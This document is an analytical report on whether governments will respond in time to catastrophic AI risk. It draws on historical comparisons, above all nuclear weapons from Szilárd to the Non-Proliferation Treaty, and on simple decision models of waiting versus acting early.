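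These figures estimate the risk of catastrophe and don't predict how governments would respond to it. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined his reference classes. Counts of government responses could be just as sensitive to the choice of cases. He offers his numbers as a starting point, and argues that they at least show which comparison a frightening or reassuring forecast depends on. For example, people should worry more about AI if they think its arrival resembles the arrival of humans among other animals.

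### Comparing cases feature by feature

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a past case can be informative without matching AI as a whole. A forecaster can list the features of AI that seem likely to affect the response, and then look for cases that share them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned such a comparison from the researcher Jonah Sinick in 2013. The summary, MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, lists six features that make a past case informative:

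1. The threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would bring global benefits.

Climate change failed this test mainly on the fifth criterion. Its worst effects fall on poor people in poor countries, so policymakers have less to fear for themselves. Sinick also judged the likely damage to be much smaller than what AI could do. Few scientists he found expected that even severe warming by 2100 would do more than begin to make some regions uninhabitable. Excluding climate change takes evidence away from both pessimists and optimists about AI. People often cite slow progress on climate change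 to predict failure on AI, but the hopeful argument that Muehlhauser wrote out the same year cited climate spending as a sign that elites take risks seriously.

Sinick found the 2008 financial crisis more informative. The recession hurt most businesses and workers, and apparently many people in power, but those in power did not recognise the danger and prevent it. He called this a "small but significant challenge" to the idea that policymakers will deal with AI risk successfully. Some policymakers had ignored warnings. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who ran the agency that regulates futures trading, proposed considering new rules for a huge and largely unregulated market in financial contracts. Senior officials, including Lawrence Summers at the Treasury, opposed her, and two years later Congress exempted most of the market from regulation. No agency was responsible for some other risks, so officials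 could assume that somebody else would handle them.

The crisis does not refute Krueger's theory that leaders will act once they realise they could die. Few leaders expected the crash, and they stood to lose money and reputation, not their lives. Some of the bankers involved even received large bonuses. But the crisis does suggest that a personal stake in a danger is not enough to make people notice it. Sinick similarly distinguished people who think AI risk is large, who may act because they expect to die otherwise, from people who think it is small, who may leave it to somebody else.

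The response to the 2008 crash fits the view that governments act after a disaster. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue within three weeks of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, and in July 2010 it passed a broad law meant to prevent another crisis. After COVID-19 struck, Congress approved far more emergency spending but did much less to prevent another pandemic.

MIRI acknowledged that the study was very shallow. Sinick's account of the financial crisis relied on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and his account of ozone loss relied on the first 100 pages of another. He looked briefly at the Cuban missile crisis, where leaders' own lives were at stake, and guessed that they had made many poor decisions. MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Choosing a famous crisis also leaves out any that regulators prevented. The criteria assume that AI threatens policymakers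 personally, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as speculative.

### Scoring four cases

The scores in this table are this report's own, not Sinick's. A case scores 2 if it fully shares a feature, 1 if it partly does, and 0 if it hardly does. The first total counts each criterion once. The others show the result if one criterion counts three times, or if AI turns out to be familiar.

| Criterion | Atomic weapons, 1939–45 | COVID-19 | Alien invasion | 2008 crisis |
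|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unpredictable timing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Little prior experience | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Difficult global coordination | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Careful work in advance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5. Personal stakes for policymakers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Global disaster or global benefit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **11** | **8** | **10** | **6** |
| Personal stakes count three times | 13 | 10 | **14** | 8 |
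| Lack of experience counts three times | **15** | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| AI is familiar (criterion 2 reversed) | 9 | **10** | 8 | 8 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Aliens get only 1 for coordination because a common enemy should make agreement easier, and 1 on the last criterion because defeating them would bring no benefit beyond survival. Atomic weapons get 1 for personal stakes because American leaders feared a German bomb but were not yet in much danger themselves. The invasion's score for timing is based on an attack without notice, and would fall if the aliens announced a date, as in Russell's story.

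With equal weights, atomic weapons fit best, but by only one point. A commenter on *How well will policymakers handle AGI?*, the LessWrong copy of Sinick's findings, also called them "the overwhelmingly best case study". This was partly because they involved a new scientific insight, gave a large advantage to whoever got them first, and could be developed in secret.

An alien invasion fits best if personal stakes get triple weight, which is roughly Krueger's position. Giving triple weight to lack of experience instead makes atomic weapons the best fit, with COVID-19 and the financial crisis much worse fits because governments had dealt with pandemics and crashes before.

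But AI may be familiar by the time it becomes a major threat. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to gain experience with it as it spreads, and Christiano expected them to get practice from smaller failures. A reader who agrees should look for comparisons that involve a familiar kind of danger, and so should reverse the scores for the second criterion. COVID-19 would then come first, and the forecast would change from an early race to a fast emergency response with little prevention.

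An alien invasion scores well but isn't useful for prediction, because there is no record of how governments or the public responded to one. That leaves three cases with known outcomes and six criteria to weight, and many sets of weights would fit those outcomes equally well. A forecaster would need many more cases to estimate the weights, or a good independent reason to think one criterion matters more than the others.

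Sinick's list also omits whether powerful people or governments gain from the danger while it grows, which may matter as much as any of the six criteria. Another commenter noted that people were making money before the 2008 crisis and did not want the boom to end, and that the boom drew technically skilled people into making money instead of reducing risk. If such gains were a seventh criterion, atomic weapons and the financial crisis would score 2 on it, and COVID-19 and an alien invasion would score 0. With equal weights, atomic weapons would then total 13 points to the invasion's 10, and the financial crisis would tie with COVID-19.

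## Whether early recognition brings restraint, tested on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons scored highest when every feature counted equally. Krueger also relies on this comparison, because he thinks governments understood the bomb before anyone had exploded one. But leaders who understand early that a technology is dangerous may decide to build it first. A more hopeful version of the argument adds that both superpowers then wanted to disarm. The history from 1933 to 1968 is detailed enough to check both claims.

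### From an idea to a weapons programme

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If each atomic reaction sets off more than one further reaction, the energy released multiplies very quickly. Szilárd knew of no material that would behave this way, but he foresaw the bomb, patented the idea, and in 1936 gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. AI Impacts, a research group, lists the patent among past attempts to deal with an unfamiliar danger early, but the patent had little effect. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, finds that it played no part in Britain's later decision to take the bomb seriously.

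In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Szilárd, by then in New York, asked other physicists not to publish anything that pointed toward a bomb. Enrico Fermi resisted, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. In April 1939 the Paris team reported that fission released enough neutrons, the particles that split the atoms, to keep a chain reaction going. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

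Szilárd did win some delays. Fermi agreed not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in reactors. German physicists had measured graphite inaccurately and came to depend on a vulnerable supply of heavy water instead. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite and the Germans seem to have missed them, so Fermi's silence may not have mattered.

Some people cite Szilárd as proof that foresight can reduce a danger. The researcher Katja Grace investigated whether this is true of him, in work introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015). According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), she found that his success was at best limited or ambiguous.

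Szilárd also tried to warn the American government. In October 1939 President Roosevelt received a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, explaining that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and suggesting that Germany was interested. According to Alexander Sachs, the economist who delivered it, Roosevelt said the aim was to see "that the Nazis don't blow us up". He set up a committee with a first budget of $6,000, but his government did little about the danger for the next two years.

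Two refugee physicists in Britain, Frisch and Peierls, changed this with a calculation. Their memo (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*) estimated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Ten months earlier, a French physicist had estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium. The true figure for a bare sphere of uranium-235 is around 50 kilograms, more than a hundred times Frisch and Peierls's estimate, but *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis fundamentally sound.

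Frisch and Peierls warned that wind would carry radioactive material for miles, and that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They had no evidence of a German project, and thought it possible that no German had had the idea. But they argued that no shelter could protect a city, so the best defence was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. They urged Britain to start production as soon as possible.

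The British government set up a committee of scientists, known as MAUD, to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was practical and would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Winston Churchill wrote that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement. The committee thought a plant that could make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants for the uranium bomb eventually cost more than 40 times as much.

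The British sent the report to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of Roosevelt's uranium committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded American colleagues to press the case. In October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt approved a much larger effort. In 1942 the army took it over as the Manhattan Project. Ord reports that the government spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years of work and $1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak the project used 0.4% of the country's economic output.

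Leaders therefore accepted an argument from theory more than three years before the first test in July 1945. But very few people took part in the decision. Congress paid for the project without knowing what most of the money was for, and Harry Truman did not receive a full briefing until 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. The public learned about the bomb after it destroyed Hiroshima. Because nobody consulted voters or the legislature, this case cannot show whether they would recognise a danger in advance.

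All five major wartime powers that looked into the bomb started a programme to build one. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union made less progress during the war because they gave the work fewer people and less money, not because their leaders thought the bomb too dangerous to build. Stalin's spies had sent him a summary of the MAUD report by autumn 1941. He gave the work modest support from 1943 and expanded it greatly after Hiroshima.

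### Fear of the enemy's bomb

Roosevelt and Churchill were mainly afraid that Germany would get the bomb first. They had much less reason to fear this after November 1944, when Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project the following month because its purpose was gone, but almost nobody followed him. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the scientists worked even faster to finish the bomb in time to use it on Japan.

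By then officials had other reasons to continue the project. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilárd that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. On 17 July Szilárd and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender on clear terms before he used the bomb, and to consider the arms race that might follow. They sent it through Byrnes, who disagreed with it, and it never reached Truman.

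A few scientists had recognised the longer-term danger earlier. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating before the bomb was ready. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think Bohr's appeal mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Their account fits the documents better, because in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the bomb secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

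American leaders faced a similar choice in 1949 about the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built and which could be a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb. An advisory committee led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, recommended against rushing to develop it. Truman met his advisers on 31 January 1950 and asked whether the Russians could build one. They said yes, and he approved the work within minutes.

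In both cases, recognising the danger early made leaders build the weapon sooner. They had good reason, since a German monopoly on atomic bombs would have been terrible and an American bomb was a real defence against it. An atomic bomb mainly endangers the country it is aimed at, so a government can reasonably hope to be safer with one than without. These cases don't show whether leaders would reason the same way about a technology that might kill its own makers.

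### Three plans to control atomic energy

After the war American officials considered giving up their monopoly through "international control", under which a world body would own or run all dangerous atomic activity. Scientists and officials had sketched such ideas since 1944, but most of the serious planning came after Hiroshima.

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published the most detailed plan, which Oppenheimer had largely drafted. Its main idea was that inspection alone would fail, because a government could run a uranium plant for electricity and later use it to make bombs. Inspectors would have to judge the government's intentions as well as its equipment. The committee therefore proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any national plant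 of that kind would be illegal, so finding one would be enough to prove a violation.

The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would still have plants on theirs. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as relying on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

The plan also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel. Oppenheimer hoped that producers could mix in other forms of the same element so that the fuel would work in a power station but not in a bomb. Critics soon pointed out that this would not be a reliable barrier, and the report itself stated that a skilled government could reverse the process.

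Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and changed its plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

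| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority and begin sharing information | Survey uranium resources, including Soviet ones | Ban atomic weapons |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The authority, which also owns all mines | The authority, with mining left to private firms | National governments |
| When the US gives up its bombs | Late, on no fixed date | After controls are working | Within three months |
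| Punishment for cheating | None specified | Swift and certain, possibly by atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| Veto in the Security Council | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits while the United States kept its bombs and made more. If the United States then abandoned the plan, it would still have known about the deposits. Truman's secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union would have to show its only two cards, its resources and its scientific progress, before the Americans decided whether to continue.

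Gromyko's plan shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs within three months and then relied on Soviet law to stop Soviet scientists from building any. But the Soviet Union had a reasonable objection even to full disarmament, because American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb when Soviet engineers did not.

### Why the talks failed

The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated the plan.

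Zaidi and Dafoe find so many reasons for the failure that removing any one would probably not have saved the talks. The most basic was the conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where Soviet plants were, while the limited inspections acceptable to Moscow would have left room for a secret programme.

Neither Stalin nor Truman wanted an agreement very much. Historians think Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb by August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of control. He did not greatly fear an arms race and thought the Soviet Union could catch up. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Truman was interested in an agreement in early 1946 but had lost hope by the middle of the year. Baruch's team preferred no deal to one that required real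 concessions. Both sides kept talking largely for propaganda.

American leaders also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He was counting partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he said controlled 97% of output by December 1945. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves could dismiss such warnings because he controlled the secret information. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

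The public, like its leaders, was inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, but 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway. The next month 67% wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% favoured control through the Security Council. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 reduced support for any kind of cooperation. Similarly, a majority that favours an AI treaty in a poll may support a promise without supporting inspections of its own country's data centres.

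The danger led several American generals, and for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, to favor attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. But the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and knew too little about where Soviet facilities were, and the public was tired of war. Zaidi and Dafoe think better intelligence and more alarm about Soviet progress could have made a strike a realistic option. Recognizing the danger more accurately might therefore have led to a war instead of a treaty.

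Both superpowers said in speeches that they wanted disarmament, and some of their advisers did want it, but the two governments did not. Zaidi and Dafoe still find it amazing that the proposals got as far as they did. Officials in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it to an international body, which few people would have predicted in 1940. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

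### Fallout, Cuba and the treaties

Governments agreed their first important limits on nuclear weapons 18 years after Hiroshima. Two frightening events came first, and both resemble warning shots.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Fallout, the radioactive dust from an explosion, landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died in September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from tests in milk and in children's teeth, which made the danger a concern for families far from the Pacific.

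The Bikini test fits the definition of a warning shot well, because it killed few people at the time and revealed a danger to millions. Yet governments took years to act. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year.

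In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. For nearly two weeks Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to force each other to back down without starting a war. A missile shot down one American plane and killed its pilot. Khrushchev then agreed to remove the missiles in return for Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said the chance of war during the crisis had been between one in three and even.

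This warning reached the leaders themselves, who had spent days fearing that they and their families might die. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The speed of these agreements supports Krueger's view that leaders act when their own lives are in danger. It also fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, because diplomats had been working on a test ban since the 1950s and had a draft ready.

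The treaty did not ban underground tests. Distant instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the American government wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Khrushchev offered no more than three. The two sides could agree to ban only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory, so the inspection problem of 1946 was still unsolved.

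The ban reduced fallout, and radioactive strontium in food declined over the following years, but it did much less to limit the weapons. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, though the later tests were all underground. The Cuban missile crisis had made leaders more careful in one way, but it had also taught Soviet officials that a weaker nuclear power has to back down, and the Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

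The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) had a different origin. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them. The five that had already tested one could keep theirs but promised to negotiate toward disarmament. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

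Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some credit, as do American promises to protect allies. The treaty succeeded partly because its restrictions fell mainly on countries without the bomb. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That seems right about what governments would accept, though partial measures left tens of thousands of warheads in place for decades.

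### How far the comparison reaches

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that drew lessons for AI from this history, and reviewed 43. Some cover the 1940s, when scientists first tried to warn governments. Others draw on Cold War strategy, international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or the safety rules for nuclear power stations.

Critics reply that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to hold. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. They also note that making a bomb requires steps with no peaceful purpose, whereas the same AI system might help one person design a medicine and another a nerve agent. The table lists the main differences that Hatz and other researchers report, with an assessment of how each should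 change a forecast.

| Difference | Atomic weapons in the 1940s | AI | Likely effect on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Rare material and large plants | Software that people can copy | Makes limits harder to enforce |
| Developers | Governments, in secret | Mostly private firms, partly in public | Helps the public notice, but adds a lobby against limits |
| Uses | Mainly one weapon, with power stations to come | Products throughout the economy | Makes a ban more costly |
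| Speed | Four years from approval to use | Fast, with an uncertain course | Leaves less time to negotiate |
| Shared shock | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing comparable | Weakens agreement on the danger |
| Value of a lead | Falls once a country can reliably strike back | No obvious limit | Gives rivals less reason to stop |

Most of these differences make restraint less likely for AI than it was for atomic weapons, but one or two make it more likely. The bomb arrived at the end of a world war, when the United States and the Soviet Union were allies becoming enemies and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers share more information and have less directly opposed interests than those two countries did then.

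The first difference is also smaller than it looks. Training an advanced AI system takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and some researchers compare these chips to uranium. Hatz reports Baker's argument that inspectors could make checking an AI agreement manageable by concentrating on this hardware. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and a finished AI model can spread without them. Groves's confidence in his uranium monopoly is also a warning to governments that expect to stay ahead by controlling a scarce input.

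AI's lack of a shock comparable to Hiroshima may matter most. Klyman and Piliero observe that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they hope policymakers will not need a similar catastrophe to regulate AI. The dates mostly support their observation. Before August 1945, a few scientists and officials proposed international control, but their governments built a bomb. Within a year of Hiroshima, both superpowers had presented plans to the United Nations. Both plans failed, but they would not have existed in that form if the bomb had remained a theory.

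Hatz accepts that the differences are large and argues that the comparison is useful anyway. She finds that researchers use it in three ways that do not depend on close likeness:

- It supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects.
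- It shows what is likely to fail. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from Baruch's plan that rivals will reject any proposal that locks in one country's lead.
- It makes bold ideas easier to discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control for AI, and they can point out that American officials once took it seriously.

Her reply is convincing about policy design, because policymakers can learn from past failures even when their own problem is different. It is less helpful for forecasting, which requires the causes of the earlier response to be present again. A diplomat can learn what to avoid from the failure of Baruch's plan, but that failure predicts the fate of an AI treaty only if today's leaders face a similar conflict between inspection and security. Her sample also favours her conclusion, because she included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history,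 and people who think it has no lessons would rarely write such a work.

### What this history predicts for AI

The nuclear case predicts that argument will persuade some leaders to take AI risk seriously, provided it comes from people they trust. The American government acted only after a letter from Einstein, a calculation by the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, and a visit from the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant. Lyman Briggs, the official in charge, had delayed it for months by filing the British reports away without showing them to his committee. Leaders are likely to notice a rival's progress sooner than a danger in their own programme. The case predicts much less about the public, because most people learned of the bomb only when it was used, whereas they can already try AI and read about its failures.

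The nuclear comparison predicts that governments will respond quickly and on a large scale, in ways that make the technology more powerful. A president who becomes convinced that superintelligence is possible is more likely to fund a national project or cut off a rival's supply of chips than to stop American companies from building it. Proposals for joint control may follow, especially after a shock, and some of their supporters will be sincere. But the race would continue during the talks, as it did in 1946.

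If governments responded to AI as they did to nuclear weapons, effective action would come late and cover only part of the danger. They would first agree on limits they could check from outside, or on keeping the technology from countries that do not yet have it. For AI, that might mean limits on very large data centres, which satellites can see, long before limits on the research inside them. The superpowers came close to nuclear war before they even agreed to the test ban. They could survive that delay because a nuclear arsenal does nothing until somebody decides to use it.

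## Whether a risk with no second chance changes what leaders do

The superpowers could learn from the Bikini test and the Cuban missile crisis because nearly everyone survived them. Bostrom's 2002 philosophy paper *Existential Risks* explained why some dangers would not allow such learning. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. For example, car theft is a personal risk that the owner can recover from, and genocide is a local risk with no recovery for its victims. He called a risk existential if it could end intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become.

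People usually manage danger by trial and error, limiting the damage and learning from it, as Congress did in regulating steamboats over 33 years and three wrecks. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for an existential risk, because nobody would be left to learn from the disaster. He added that people's attitudes and institutions developed through dangers that humanity survived, such as influenza, Chernobyl and the world wars, so their fear may be poorly matched to one it might not survive.

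This argument is about what leaders should do, and Bostrom was not confident that they would do it. He expected democracies to struggle to act decisively before a visible demonstration of the danger, and warned that the demonstration "might itself be the end". Krueger starts from the same facts but is more hopeful, because he expects leaders who understand the danger to fear for their own lives.

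### Failures that leave no record

History cannot settle which of them is right, because nobody would be left to record a failure. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculate how far this can distort the record. If 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and only one planet in ten keeps its inhabitants after an eruption, then about 500 planets have the eruption and 50 of those still have inhabitants afterwards. Scientists on 50 of the 550 planets still inhabited, or 9%, would find an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive the disaster, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however likely it had been.

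Ćirković and his colleagues wrote mainly about natural dangers, for which scientists can partly correct the error by counting asteroids in space instead of craters on Earth. The 2005 paper *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses the age of the Earth. If cosmic disasters were very frequent, almost all intelligent civilisations would have appeared much earlier in their planets' history than humans did. Neither correction works for a newly invented technology.

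The record of how governments respond has a similar bias. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations invent a technology that destroys half of those that fail to restrain it in advance. If 300 restrain it and 700 wait, 650 survive, including 350 that waited. A historian who could study only the survivors would overestimate leaders' foresight, because 46% of the survivors had acted in advance, compared with 30% of all 1,000. Waiting would also look safer to her than it was, because the 350 civilisations that waited and were destroyed would be missing from her record.

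Some societies have faced a risk with no second chance and not survived it. In 149 BC the Carthaginians handed over their weapons to Rome in the hope that it would spare their city, but Rome destroyed it three years later. Greek and Roman writers recorded what happened. A disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to record it, so every set of past cases used to predict responses to AI risk lacks the ones that would matter most.

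### Acting early without feedback

People might still have solved some distant problem at the first attempt, without any chance to learn from mistakes. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) describes a search for such cases. Rick Korzekwa, its main author, looked into 20 leads on problems that people had tried to address a decade or more in advance. He spent about half an hour on each and scored it out of ten on seven criteria. A case scored highly if people acted many years ahead, the threat was new and severe, the solution required a complex prediction and had few other uses, other scientists showed little concern, and people got little feedback on whether their solution was working.

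The final score was a weighted average, with weights of 20 out of 44 for the number of years in advance and 10 for lack of feedback. Szilárd's efforts to keep nuclear research secret, which AI Impacts had studied earlier, scored 7.24. None of the new cases scored higher, and their average was 5.6. The hotline between Washington and Moscow scored only about 3.9, because governments set it up after the danger had appeared.

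The cases differed from AI risk most in how much feedback people got. They averaged 3.8 out of 10 for lack of feedback, and none scored above 7. Even people who seemed to have no chance to practise usually had some. Before Hurricane Katrina, officials in New Orleans could learn from earlier hurricanes. The Swiss army, which prepared mountain fortresses against an invasion that never came, could watch how other countries' defences performed.

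AI Impacts offers two readings of this result. Feedback may be so common that people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too. Or AI may be a rare exception, because people have to control the first dangerous system on the first attempt.

The highest-scoring new case supports the first reading more than the survey suggests. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use could make bacteria resistant to it. The survey puts his warning more than 20 years before the first documented cases, but doctors had reported resistant bacteria in patients by 1942, so the problem had already begun when he spoke.

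AI developers also get plenty of feedback, since their systems misbehave often and in public. Defenders of the second reading do not dispute this, but they doubt that lessons from systems too weak to defeat humanity will apply to one that could. The survey cannot settle that doubt, because no all-or-nothing failure could appear in the history Korzekwa searched. His scores are also very uncertain, because he spent half an hour on each case. The search does suggest that governments have hardly any practice at solving a problem without feedback, so a forecast that they will do so with AI has little precedent.

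### When waiting pays

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to wait for a first disaster. Suppose a government can remove a danger now at a cost of 5. If it waits, a disaster happens with probability *p*. With probability *q* that disaster is survivable, in which case it costs 1 and the government then pays 5 to prevent another. Otherwise the loss is 1,000. The expected cost of waiting is:

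*p* × [6*q* + 1,000 × (1 − *q*)]

For a fully recoverable risk, *q* is 1. If *p* is 10%, the average loss from waiting is 0.6, much less than 5. A legislator who puts off a safety law until after an accident may therefore be acting reasonably, at least if he counts the victims' losses correctly.

Even a small chance that the first disaster is final can reverse this result. If *p* is still 10% and the government's chance of surviving the first disaster (*q*) is 90%, the expected loss from waiting is about 10.5, twice the loss from acting. Waiting has the lower expected loss only if *q* is above about 96%.

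| Chance of a disaster (*p*) | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of surviving the first one (*q*) is |
|---|---|
| 50% | above 99.6% |
| 10% | above 95.6% |
| 1% | above 50.3% |
| 0.01% | anything at all |

In the last row, the expected loss from waiting is at most 0.1, even if the first disaster is certain to be fatal. Two leaders could therefore agree that AI offers no second chance and still disagree about what to do, if one puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and the other at one in 10,000. With the losses assumed here, waiting has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is below 0.5%.

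In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk at 3% and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. If the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 30 by the expert's estimate and 3.8 by the forecaster's. A government that could remove the danger by spending 5 should do so if it believes the expert, but probably not if it believes the forecaster.

The example favors early action because it assumes that the action works. If acting only halves the danger, with *p* at 10% and *q* at 90%, it leads to a total loss of about 10.3, barely less than the 10.5 or so from waiting. A leader who doubts that a treaty would hold therefore has a reason to delay even if he is frightened.

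Scientists faced a choice of this kind in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts the first atomic test as the first existential risk that people created, because some people at the time thought it could do this, although it could not. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the atomic bomb project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. His colleague Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, said there had never been any real chance of it.

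If Compton's account is accurate, he set a far stricter limit for this danger than anyone set for the bomb's ordinary dangers, which supports Krueger. But the calculations were reassuring, so nobody had to give up the bomb, and physicists settled the question largely among themselves. They could also calculate the risk from known physics, which nobody can do for AI.

### How a rival changes the decision

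So far one government has decided for the whole world. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a rival, in a model that he first published in December 2025. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. If the AI is safe, the leader wins a prize worth *V*. If it is not, both states suffer the same loss, *D*. The chance that the AI is safe is *π*, deploying it costs *I*, and the follower receives a share *S* of the prize, which Tan assumes is close to zero. The payoffs are:

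leader = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. If the follower gets nothing, leading is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however terrible the disaster would be.

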